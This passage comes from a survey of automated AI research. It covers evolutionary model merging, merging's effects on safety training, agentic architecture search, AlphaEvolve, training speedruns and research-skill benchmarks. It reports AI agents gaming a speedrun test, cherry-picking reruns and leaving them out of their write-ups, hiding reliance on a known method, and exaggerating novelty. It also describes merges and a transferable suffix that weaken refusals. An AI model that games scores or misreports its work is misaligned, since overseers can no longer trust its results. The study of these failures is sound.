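Later results do not support a general ranking of merging methods. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested merging on four model families, using twelve publicly available fine-tuned models for each base model and sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than the base model and each of the fine-tuned models it combined. Without careful tuning, TIES and several newer methods made performance worse. These results may differ from earlier ones because public models vary more in their training than the specialist models in a controlled experiment.

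### Evolving the settings of a merge

All of these methods have settings, such as how many changes to keep and how heavily to weight each model. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, automated the choice of these settings in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). Sakana AI (2024) reports that its researchers had first tried to merge Japanese and mathematical models by hand and found no good combination.

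The first search uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). The algorithm keeps a normal distribution over the settings, with a centre $m$, a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$ that describes the distribution's shape. It repeats three steps.

1. It samples a group of candidates, $x_i = m + \sigma z_i$ with $z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$. Each candidate is a complete list of settings.
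2. It merges the parent models with each list and scores the resulting model.
3. It moves the centre to a weighted average of the best candidates and updates the step size and the shape. If the good candidates combined a high weight for one parent with a low weight for another, later samples will spread out in that direction.

The algorithm needs only the scores, so it can maximise the share of correct answers directly, whereas ordinary training needs a measure that changes smoothly with the weights.

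Akiba and colleagues combined TIES with DARE. The method can give each layer its own mixing weights, but they saw no notable gain from this with their small amount of data. The model they report has only two settings for each of its three parents, a weight and the share of changes to keep. With six settings, their formula for the number of candidates per round, $4 + \lfloor 3\ln 6\rfloor$, gives 9. The search tried 1,000 candidates in all, or about 111 rounds. Each candidate answered 1,069 questions, for a total of more than a million answers.

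The second search changes the path that data takes through the layers and keeps the weights fixed. Data may go from a layer of model A to a layer of model B, for example. With 64 layers to choose from and a path of 60 steps, there are about $10^{109}$ possible paths. Akiba and colleagues found that reordered layers often worked badly, so they kept the layers in order, repeated the whole sequence three times and searched only over which of the 192 positions to include. This leaves $2^{192}$, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$, possibilities.

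A layer may receive signals of a different size from those it received in training, so the search also sets a scaling factor for each jump between layers. Performance fell by more than 20 percent without these factors. Unlike averaging, this method can in principle combine models with different base models. However, the combined model is larger than either parent, and the scaling did not work when one parent had been fine-tuned for much longer.

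### The Japanese models and their parents

The search combined Shisa Gamma, a Japanese model, with two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. All three were fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base. The mathematics test had 250 questions that the search had not used, and an answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The second test averaged scores on nine general Japanese-language tasks.

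| Model | Mathematics in Japanese (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Search over mixing weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Search over layer paths | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches | 55.2 | 66.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored 50.4 percent on the mathematics test and GPT-4 scored 78.8. Both models are now old, but comparing the merged model with its parents still shows what the search contributed. The same merging method with settings from a popular tutorial reached 35.2 percent, so choosing better settings added 17 points. Fine-tuning a parent on the 1,069 questions used in the search reached 43.2 percent at best and usually damaged the model's general Japanese. The 3-point gain from using both searches is too small to be reliable on a test of 250 questions.

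The merged model seems to have combined two abilities its parents already had. WizardMath scored 83.2 percent on English questions of the same kind, and its poor result on the Japanese questions came partly from answering in English. Akiba and colleagues examined a later merge, made by changing the layer path, and found that it succeeded in some cases where its mathematics parent had reasoned correctly in the wrong language, and in others where that parent had misunderstood the Japanese question or reasoned badly. The merged model scored well above both parents on the combined task, but there is no evidence that it was better at mathematics than WizardMath was in English.

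The search also gave the three models weights that added up to nearly 2, so the best merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. In a slightly modified version of the search, adding eight irrelevant parent models, such as a German one and a biomedical one, lowered the score from 50.0 to 40.8 percent.

Akiba and colleagues used the same method to merge Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They scored answers by their overlap with Japanese reference answers. The merged model scored 19.7 on 500 general questions, compared with LLaVA's 14.3, and 51.2 on 50 questions about images of Japan, compared with LLaVA's 41.1. A TIES merge without search scored 16.0 and 46.5 on the same tests. The second test is very small. Answers in the wrong language scored zero, so some of the gain again came from answering in Japanese.

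The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. Two open-source packages, MergeKit and Optuna Hub, have included the method since its first release.

### A population of specialists

In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) kept a population of merged models, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. They began with three 8-billion-parameter models they had tuned for programming, operating-system commands and database queries.

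CycleQD stores its models in three grids, one each for programming, operating systems and databases. In the programming grid, a model's column and row depend on its operating system and database scores, and each cell keeps only the model with the best programming score. The other two grids work the same way with the skills swapped. In each generation, CycleQD creates a child model from two parents in one grid, and the child is considered for a cell in all three. The next generation takes its parents from the next grid, so each grid supplies the parents for 400 of the 1,200 generations.

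The child's task vector is a mix of its parents' vectors, in random proportions that add up to 1. This alone would make the search very narrow. Every descendant would be some combination of the three original task vectors, and with proportions that must add up to 1, there would be only two numbers left to choose. CycleQD therefore also mutates the child. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits each matrix $\tau_l$ in the task vector into simple components, and rescales each component by a random factor in the vector $w$:

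$$\tau_l = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; U\,\Sigma\,\operatorname{diag}(w)\,V^{\top}$$

The search can now strengthen some components of a skill and weaken others, which mixing whole task vectors cannot do. It changes models only along directions that fine-tuning had already used, because Kuroki and colleagues found that purely random changes led to overfitting.

For the final test, the researchers merged the best model from each grid into one. The merged model outperformed conventional fine-tuning on the three skills, and its average score was about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's. However, the researchers had removed operating-system problems that neither the specialists nor the GPT models could solve. This saved computation, but those problems could have shown whether the merged model had gained a skill that its parents lacked.

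### Making the scores cheaper

Merging models takes little computation, but testing each merged model takes a lot. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, estimated that Akiba and colleagues' 1,000 trials would take well over a month on one high-end consumer graphics card. Their own method cuts the computation for scoring about fiftyfold by testing each candidate on only 2 percent of the questions. They built it on Mergenetic, their open-source library for evolutionary merging.

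MERGE³ reduces the noise from such a small sample with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use for tests such as the SAT. It models the chance that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i\cdot\gamma_m+\beta_i)}$$

where $\gamma_m$ describes the model's abilities, $\alpha_i$ the abilities that the question requires and $\beta_i$ its difficulty. The parents first answer every question, which reveals their abilities. MERGE³ then assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, so it needs only a few answers to estimate the weights of that sum. It can then predict the results on the untested questions.

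Suppose a candidate correctly answers 12 of 20 questions sampled from a set of 1,000, for a raw score of 60 percent. If the method predicts an average success rate of 55 percent on the other 980, the estimated score on the full set is $(12 + 539)/1000$, or 55.1 percent. The prediction corrects for a sample that happened to be easy. On mathematics questions in Japanese, the resulting model was competitive with a model that a search had selected using the full set.

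The shortcut assumes that a merged model's abilities are roughly a weighted sum of its parents' abilities. When the parents' task vectors interfere, a merge can lose an ability that both parents had, and a weighted sum will not predict this loss well. Mencattini and colleagues argue that the assumption needs to hold only for successful merges, since the search discards the others.

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to try fewer poor candidates. *Darwin Family* (2026) first estimates which parts of each model matter for reasoning, then concentrates the evolutionary search there. An adjustable setting controls how heavily the search relies on those estimates.

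### Models that choose or write the merge

A search can also learn from merges that other people have already tested. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict whether plain averaging, TIES or SLERP will work best for a given pair of models. SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. The network compares the two models' weights and their responses to a few sample inputs, without building or testing any merge.

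Averaging was best for 96 of the 240 training pairs, SLERP for 88 and TIES for 56. With more than two models, the order also matters, because merging A with B and then adding C can give a different result from merging B with C and then adding A. Four models can be merged in 24 orders and with 27 sequences of methods, which gives 648 possible plans.

Bolton and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a specialist and a non-specialist each merge closed. If the specialist scores 80 and the other model 40, a merge that scores 66 closes 65 percent of the gap. SimMerge closed an average of 65.0 percent of the gap across programming, mathematics, multilingual tasks and work with retrieved documents and tools, compared with 41.8 percent for the best single method. The predictor was trained on models with 7 billion parameters, but it also beat the fixed methods on models with 111 billion.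 Three-way merges of these larger models still scored 7.8 percent below the specialist on average.

While SimMerge selects from existing methods, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024) had a language model write new ones in *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* A copy of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 3,000 merging programs in each of three rounds, and typically 100 to 300 per round ran. The researchers used each working program to merge three other models' task vectors into the original model, then tested the result. They then trained the program-writing copy to prefer the kinds of programs that had scored well.

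On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the original model scored 70.1 percent, the best merge by task arithmetic 71.9 and the best merge by a machine-written program 76.1. On MATH, a harder set, both methods' best merges scored 8.5 percent. The GSM8K comparison favours the machine-written programs, because the best was picked from hundreds of working programs, while task arithmetic had only 27 combinations of settings to try. The researchers also tested 15 finalists on the test questions and reported the best three, which probably accounts for no more than about two points of the 4.2-point lead over task arithmetic. One example program in the paper is just a weighted sum with specific numbers written in, so finer tuning may explain part of the gain.

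The paper's title mentions recursive self-improvement. The designer did improve between rounds, but through training on its earlier programs, not through the merges. Every program started from the original model, and no merged model took over writing programs.

### Larger models and current use

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit changes with size. They tested 10,866 merges of models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, using up to nine specialists in areas of mathematics, science and programming. The average loss for a base with $N$ parameters and $k$ specialists closely followed

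$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid N,k] = L_\infty(N) + \frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

where $L_\infty(N)$ is the level that merging approaches as specialists are added, $A(N)$ is the size of the possible gain, and $b$ is a small correction. The second term has this form because averaging $k$ task vectors reduces their random differences in proportion to $1/k$. With $b = 0$, moving from one specialist to five achieves 80 percent of the possible gain, and a sixth adds about 3 percent. In the experiments, the curve flattened at about five or six.

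Larger models were easier to merge, and the differences between methods shrank as models grew. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) had found the same two patterns with models of up to 64 billion parameters. If these patterns hold for the largest models, searching over merging methods would improve those models less. However, the formula describes the average over many combinations of specialists, and the best combination, which a search tries to find, may be well above average.

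Merging has become a routine tool for people who work with openly published models. Mencattini and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the models on a leading public ranking in early 2025 were merges. None were made by evolutionary search, and they attribute this to the amount of computing the search requires. Song and Zheng describe merging as a mainstream part of language model development. Merging is most useful where separate teams have tuned the same base model for different purposes, and where training one model on everything would be expensive, or impossible because the data is private.

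Recent work merges models that act as agents. This is less reliable, because an agent's early mistakes change the situations it faces later, so the effects of a small loss of skill can grow over a long task. *AgentPatch* (2026) reports that merging agents that use images and tools preserved some skills but severely damaged others, and it proposes a repair for the weak ones. *BACAM* (2026) adds specialist models one at a time, so developers don't have to keep all the earlier ones for a new merge. *ARM* (2026) also repairs weak skills, by transplanting a few units from the specialists, but it works only if all the models share an architecture and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces.

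A merged model can also fit its tests too closely. Akiba and colleagues discuss Automerger, an experiment that repeatedly merged two random models from the top 20 of a public ranking and submitted the results to that ranking. They predicted that the merged models would become specialised in the ranking's benchmarks.

### Effects on safety training

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and this behavior is stored in the weights like any other skill. Merging can therefore preserve it, weaken it or make it dominant, depending on the models being merged.

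A merged model can still refuse harmful requests if all its parent models have had safety training. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five such models in pairs, and the ten resulting models complied with almost none of a standard set of harmful requests. But the merged models also inherited weaknesses from their shared base model, so a method that bypassed one model's safeguards was likely to work on others in the family.

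*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Hammoud and colleagues that adding a misaligned model to a merge of safe ones can make the merged model unsafe. An automated search that draws on hundreds of public models could easily include a misaligned one.

Merging a safety-trained model with the base model it was built from has a similar effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such mixtures for two models with 12 and 7 billion parameters. As the base's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to the base's level. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed, so merging removed restraint without adding dangerous knowledge. The paper argues that merging creates no new risk when the base is already public, because a merged model is at least as safe as the base. The two tests don't establish this, because a base model follows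 instructions poorly, while a mixture may keep much of the tuned model's usefulness and refuse less.

Merging can also destroy an ability that one of the models had. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* combined a small model trained to recognise harmful prompts with another trained to refuse them. The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, which ought to limit interference, yet the refusal training overwrote the ability to classify prompts.

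Some remedies use merging itself. If fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, a researcher can calculate a task vector for safety by comparing a model that has had safety training with the same model without it, then add that vector to the weakened model. Song and Zheng's survey also covers LED-Merging, which locates the units that matter most for safety and for each task, and keeps conflicting changes to them apart.

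A search can also test merged models for safety while it runs. Akiba and colleagues scored only the quality of answers, and they warn that their study did not cover alignment. MERGE³ can already optimise several scores at once, keeping every merge that no other merge matches or beats on all of them. One of those scores could measure how often a merge refuses harmful requests, provided the search also penalises refusing harmless ones.

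## Agents that work on architectures and training methods

Merging recombines what existing models have learned. An agent that designs a new network, or a new way to train one, has more freedom, but it has to train a model to score each candidate. Neural architecture search automated part of this work before language models could write useful code, but it varied a network's layout only within limits that people set.

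### A language model sets up the search

Experts had to set those limits, and they usually had to set new ones for each new kind of task. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had a language model set them instead. A language model can write any network as code, so it could also do the whole search, but each of its proposals is close to a fresh guess, and it does not work through combinations of choices systematically. The paper's system, AgentNAS, therefore splits the work into three phases.

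1. A planning agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the dataset analysed and proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with a training recipe. Another agent writes the code. Each network trains for 30 percent of its full schedule, and the planner sees the scores before it proposes more. After at most 160 networks, the eight best train in full, and the winner becomes the seed.
2. The language model turns the seed into a fixed frame with up to 20 slots, and writes up to eight interchangeable parts for each. Most slots hold a whole stage of the network. Others sit between stages and do nothing at first, so that the search can add a step there. One extra slot changes the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.
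3. A conventional evolutionary algorithm tries up to 160 combinations of parts. It starts from the seed, slightly altered copies of it and some random combinations. The eight best again train in full.

Choosing one of eight parts for each of 20 slots gives $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible combinations. An early version that made every operation a slot allowed about $10^{90}$. A search that tests 160 combinations can succeed only if most of the parts are already sensible.

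Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS once on each of 17 tasks, including image recognition, audio tagging and heart recordings, and it beat the published results on 11. They repeated the whole process ten times on six of the tasks, and the table gives the average errors.

| Task | Best published method | Language model alone | After the conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical images (% error) | 48.23 | 47.42 | 45.21 |
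| Tiled photographs (% error) | 7.72 | 10.34 | 9.09 |
| Chess positions (% error) | 31.17 | 36.59 | 34.59 |
| Hand gestures (% error) | 6.37 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| Fluid flow (relative error × 1,000) | 8 | 5.73 | 6.57 |
| Encoded language (% error) | 2.08 | 1.64 | 2.10 |

AgentNAS beat the published methods on three of these six tasks in the single runs, but its ten-run average beat them on only two. On the language task, the single run had an error of 0.49 percent, less than a quarter of the ten-run average. The conventional search gave a statistically significant improvement on only the first three tasks in the table.

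The choice of search algorithm mattered less than the space the language model had built. On the tiled photographs, 160 random combinations from that space reached an error of 11.28 percent, while a thousand random designs from einspace, an earlier and much more open search space, got no lower than 69.10 percent. For fluid flow, the language model built a poor space. Every part it offered for the most important layers worked much like the original, so the search had little variety to choose from. Two weaker models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6, sometimes wrote parts that were defective or failed their checks.

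All 17 tasks are small or medium-sized, and each network had to fit on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. Jeong and colleagues did not test large networks or text-generating networks, so the results give little indication of whether the method could improve a leading language model.

### AlphaEvolve

AgentNAS searches among parts that a language model has written in advance, whereas AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, writes new code throughout the search. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluation function. The system then picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few other good ones, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. One of Google's Gemini models returns an edit, the evaluator runs the edited program, and the system adds promising versions to the archive. The loop resembles that of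 the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that AlphaEvolve edits other programs, not its own code.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made Google's own computing more efficient. It found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent speedup of a matrix-multiplication routine shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another common routine, by up to 32.5 percent, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

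The first routine sped up by far more than the training as a whole because it accounts for only a small share of the training time. If it takes up a share $f$ of that time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the time saved is

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.19f$$

A total saving of 1 percent means that $f$ is about 5 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so in this case AI slightly sped up the training of its own successors.

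AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The standard method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, calls AlphaEvolve's method the first improvement in that setting in 56 years, and adds that people chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided that the result mattered.

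Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, combined this kind of code search with a designer that can edit itself, as in Hyperagents. Their system designs optimisers, which are programs that look for the lowest value of a function by trying different inputs. A small trained network guides each optimiser. One agent rewrites the code, including the network's layout and training procedure, while another rewrites both agents' instructions. Every new version goes through training and receives the score

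$$s = \frac{f_0 - f_T}{f_0 - f^{*}}$$

where $f_0$ is the value at the start, $f_T$ is the best value found and $f^{*}$ is the true minimum. An optimiser that gets from 100 down to 10 when the minimum is 0 scores 0.9.

Yu and colleagues report a "performance leap" of 121.7, 114.7 and 104.3 percent over the best human-made optimisers on three kinds of problem after 100 rounds with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No score can exceed 1, so these figures are probably ratios, which would mean gains of about 22, 15 and 4 percent. A comparison with human designs does not by itself show whether the self-editing contributed.

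### Edit, train, measure, repeat

A search over training methods can be much simpler than AlphaEvolve. In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, runs it and measures the score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup as having a fixed objective, either lower training loss or better efficiency, and many automatically scored trials.

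The company Prime Intellect ran a similar loop on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Its agents had to bring the average loss on held-out text below 3.28 in the fewest training steps. Each agent had a machine with eight high-end graphics processors, a rulebook listing what it could edit, and instructions never to stop or ask for help. The rulebook also set a standard of statistical significance, which makes it harder to claim a record from a lucky run.

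Prime Intellect reported that its agents beat the human baseline. Most of the winning changes were to the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into updates to the weights. The agents refined familiar techniques by rescaling the updates, limiting their size, keeping the learning rate high for longer and averaging the weights near the end of training.

OpenAI ran a contest with a similar format for people. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 participants competed to get the lowest loss from a model that trained in ten minutes and fit, along with its code, in 16 megabytes. Their use of coding agents shaped the contest.

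A narrow score also encourages reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a test in which models had to speed up an image classifier's training while keeping its accuracy at 94 percent. The record was 1.98 seconds on one graphics processor. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it, so the researchers let them start from an older program that took 2.59 seconds. Claude Fable 5 set a new record, but it also gamed the test.

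Even an agent that searches honestly can miss good ideas if all its trials are short and small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training improvements that barely help small models, or even harm them, but become more valuable as computation grows. In Davidson's invented example, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. An agent that tests only at the smaller scale would measure a 10 percent gain, and could reject the idea if its results vary by that much between runs.

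Testing at larger scales takes a lot of computing time. OpenRSI, a group of academic and industry researchers, has previewed a benchmark for such tests but has not yet reported results. In one sample task, an agent designs an optimiser and must show that it helps on six models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. One attempt takes 18,432 hours of graphics-processor time, or six days on 128 processors.

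### Speeding up a small training program

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the old one. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

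Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute speedups and considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative. The speedups depend heavily on how much the original code can be improved, and a real training run would not speed up by the same factor. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent reduction in Gemini's training time is closer to what may be left to gain in code that experts have already worked on.

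Speed-ups also multiply, so the figure of 52 exaggerates the difference between the models. Three separate changes that each double the speed make a program eight times as fast. Counted in doublings, the result rose from 1.6 to 5.7 in eleven months, while the person's result is exactly 2. The later model therefore found between three and four times as many doublings, which is still a large improvement, although its speed-up was about 17 times as large. Anthropic's comparison also doesn't show how much speed-up a person could achieve with more than eight hours.

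*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how much a better model helps a person do this work. Participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The study did not measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

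### Weak models supervising strong ones

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a weak model supervise the training of a strong one and measuring how much of its ability the strong model still shows despite the weak model's mistakes.

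The experiment's score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor $s_w$ is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling $s_c$ is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method that produces a score of $s$ recovers this share of the gap:

$$\frac{s-s_w}{s_c-s_w}$$

If the floor were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, recovering 23 percent of the gap would give a score of 64.6 percent, and recovering 97 percent would give 79.4 percent.

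Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment to test them, and shared their findings with one another. Several agents worked at once, for a combined 800 hours, and used about $18,000 of computation. That is ten times as many hours as the two researchers worked, if each worked 40.

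People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic also reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious weakness, because such research is meant to find methods for supervising the most capable models. An agent that makes hundreds of attempts on one small model may find a method that depends on that model's peculiarities.

A later experiment had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. It then used the results on several safety benchmarks to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the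 agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They regard this work as safer to automate than work that would have to be tested by flawed human judgment, because people could miss an agent's mistakes.

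### Older benchmarks of research skill

Researchers built several benchmarks for AI research skill in 2024 and 2025. MLE-bench contains 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and compares agents' scores with the human leaderboards. PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers, and a language model grades the work against a detailed rubric. CORE-Bench also tests reproduction but gives agents the original code and data.

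RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, has human experts and AI agents work on seven research-engineering problems under the same conditions. METR reasoned that if agents do much worse than experts with equal resources, they probably can't automate the experts' work. In the original 2024 tests, the best agents outscored the experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had much longer.

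These benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest. Models reproduced about 20 percent of the results in CORE-Bench in 2024 and came close to the highest achievable score fifteen months later. Experts had eight hours per problem in RE-Bench, and METR has since estimated that Claude Mythos Preview can handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite RE-Bench and MLE-bench as examples of tests that leave out open-ended research.

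Replacing benchmarks is expensive if the new ones include a human comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists complete every task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of designing the tasks.

Other benchmarks try to measure whether agents can find new methods. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) used seven research competitions with unsolved problems. The best agent at the time closed 9.3 percent of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. A language model also rated how innovative the agents' ideas were, but its ratings did not match how well the ideas worked. The newer *MLS-Bench* has 140 tasks in 12 fields. An agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system and show that the improvement holds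 in other settings and scales, which makes it harder to succeed by tuning for a single test.

### Inventing a training method

An agent can improve a fixed score by making many small changes, testing each one, and keeping or discarding it. A new method may need several changes before it works at all, and early results can be worse than the baseline. The agent then has to judge whether the idea is wrong or just unfinished, which it can't do from the score alone.

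*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which tests whether AI agents can invent a post-training technique that beats a strong existing baseline. Post-training is the further training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text. The research group Epoch AI gave two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

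Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. With SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Any new technique with a similar improvement would have counted, so the agents did not have to rediscover SDPO.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small gain, apparently by copying methods it already knew. By a generous measure, this gain was 35 percent of SDPO's. However, Sol's method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from chance differences between almost identical training runs. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded the gain from reruns, the figure fell to 15 percent. If SDPO raised a score from 50 to 60, for example, Sol's method would raise it to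 53.5 by the generous measure and 51.5 by the stricter one.

Picking the best of many near-identical runs inflates a score, just as picking the luckiest of 25 equal agents does. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements, while Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

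Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave detailed explanations of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had relied on. Owen and Bye do not claim to know how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, a person would have to check every result, which reduces the benefit of automating the research.

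Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the models tested by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not say so in its write-up, but it had searched the code for "SDPO" while working. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

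The runs by models that knew the paper suggest that a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. Fable 5.1 abandoned a good idea because its own implementation did not work. An agent that follows the score too closely makes this kind of mistake, though a person who had trouble reproducing a paper might also give up.

InnovationEval and the weak-to-strong experiment seem to point in opposite directions, even though the agents in both had to devise a training method and had a score to guide them. One difference is that the weak-to-strong agents competed with about a week of work by two people, whereas the InnovationEval agents had to match a finished research paper. InnovationEval also covers only one invention so far, so it is a weak basis for a general estimate. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models do far better than models from a year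 earlier would have.

### Research questions without a score

Much of AI research has no score to improve and instead requires choosing a hypothesis, deciding what evidence would settle it and recognising when to start again. One way to test agents on such work is to submit their papers for review without revealing who wrote them. In 2025, the system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a conference workshop, and reviewers scored one of them above the acceptance threshold.

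Kirgis and colleagues argue that having a paper accepted is weak evidence of research ability. In experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Papers are also cheap to generate, so a developer could submit many and report only the accepted ones.

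Kirgis and colleagues instead ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and a separate budget for graphics processors. They also had full access to the web, but could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

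The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clearly rejected, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their best mark was a 3 out of 4 for one paper's originality. The agents proposed research directions similar to the human authors', but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings.

The agents also managed their time badly. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the money for model calls unspent, although their papers did not meet their own standard for success. As instructed, they had sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly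 responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a small sample. To check whether the scaffold, the software around the model, caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models and improved scaffolds.

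METR has found a similar difference between tasks that a program can check and tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. In one task that required judgment, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of these evaluations useful.

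## What AI companies report about their own research

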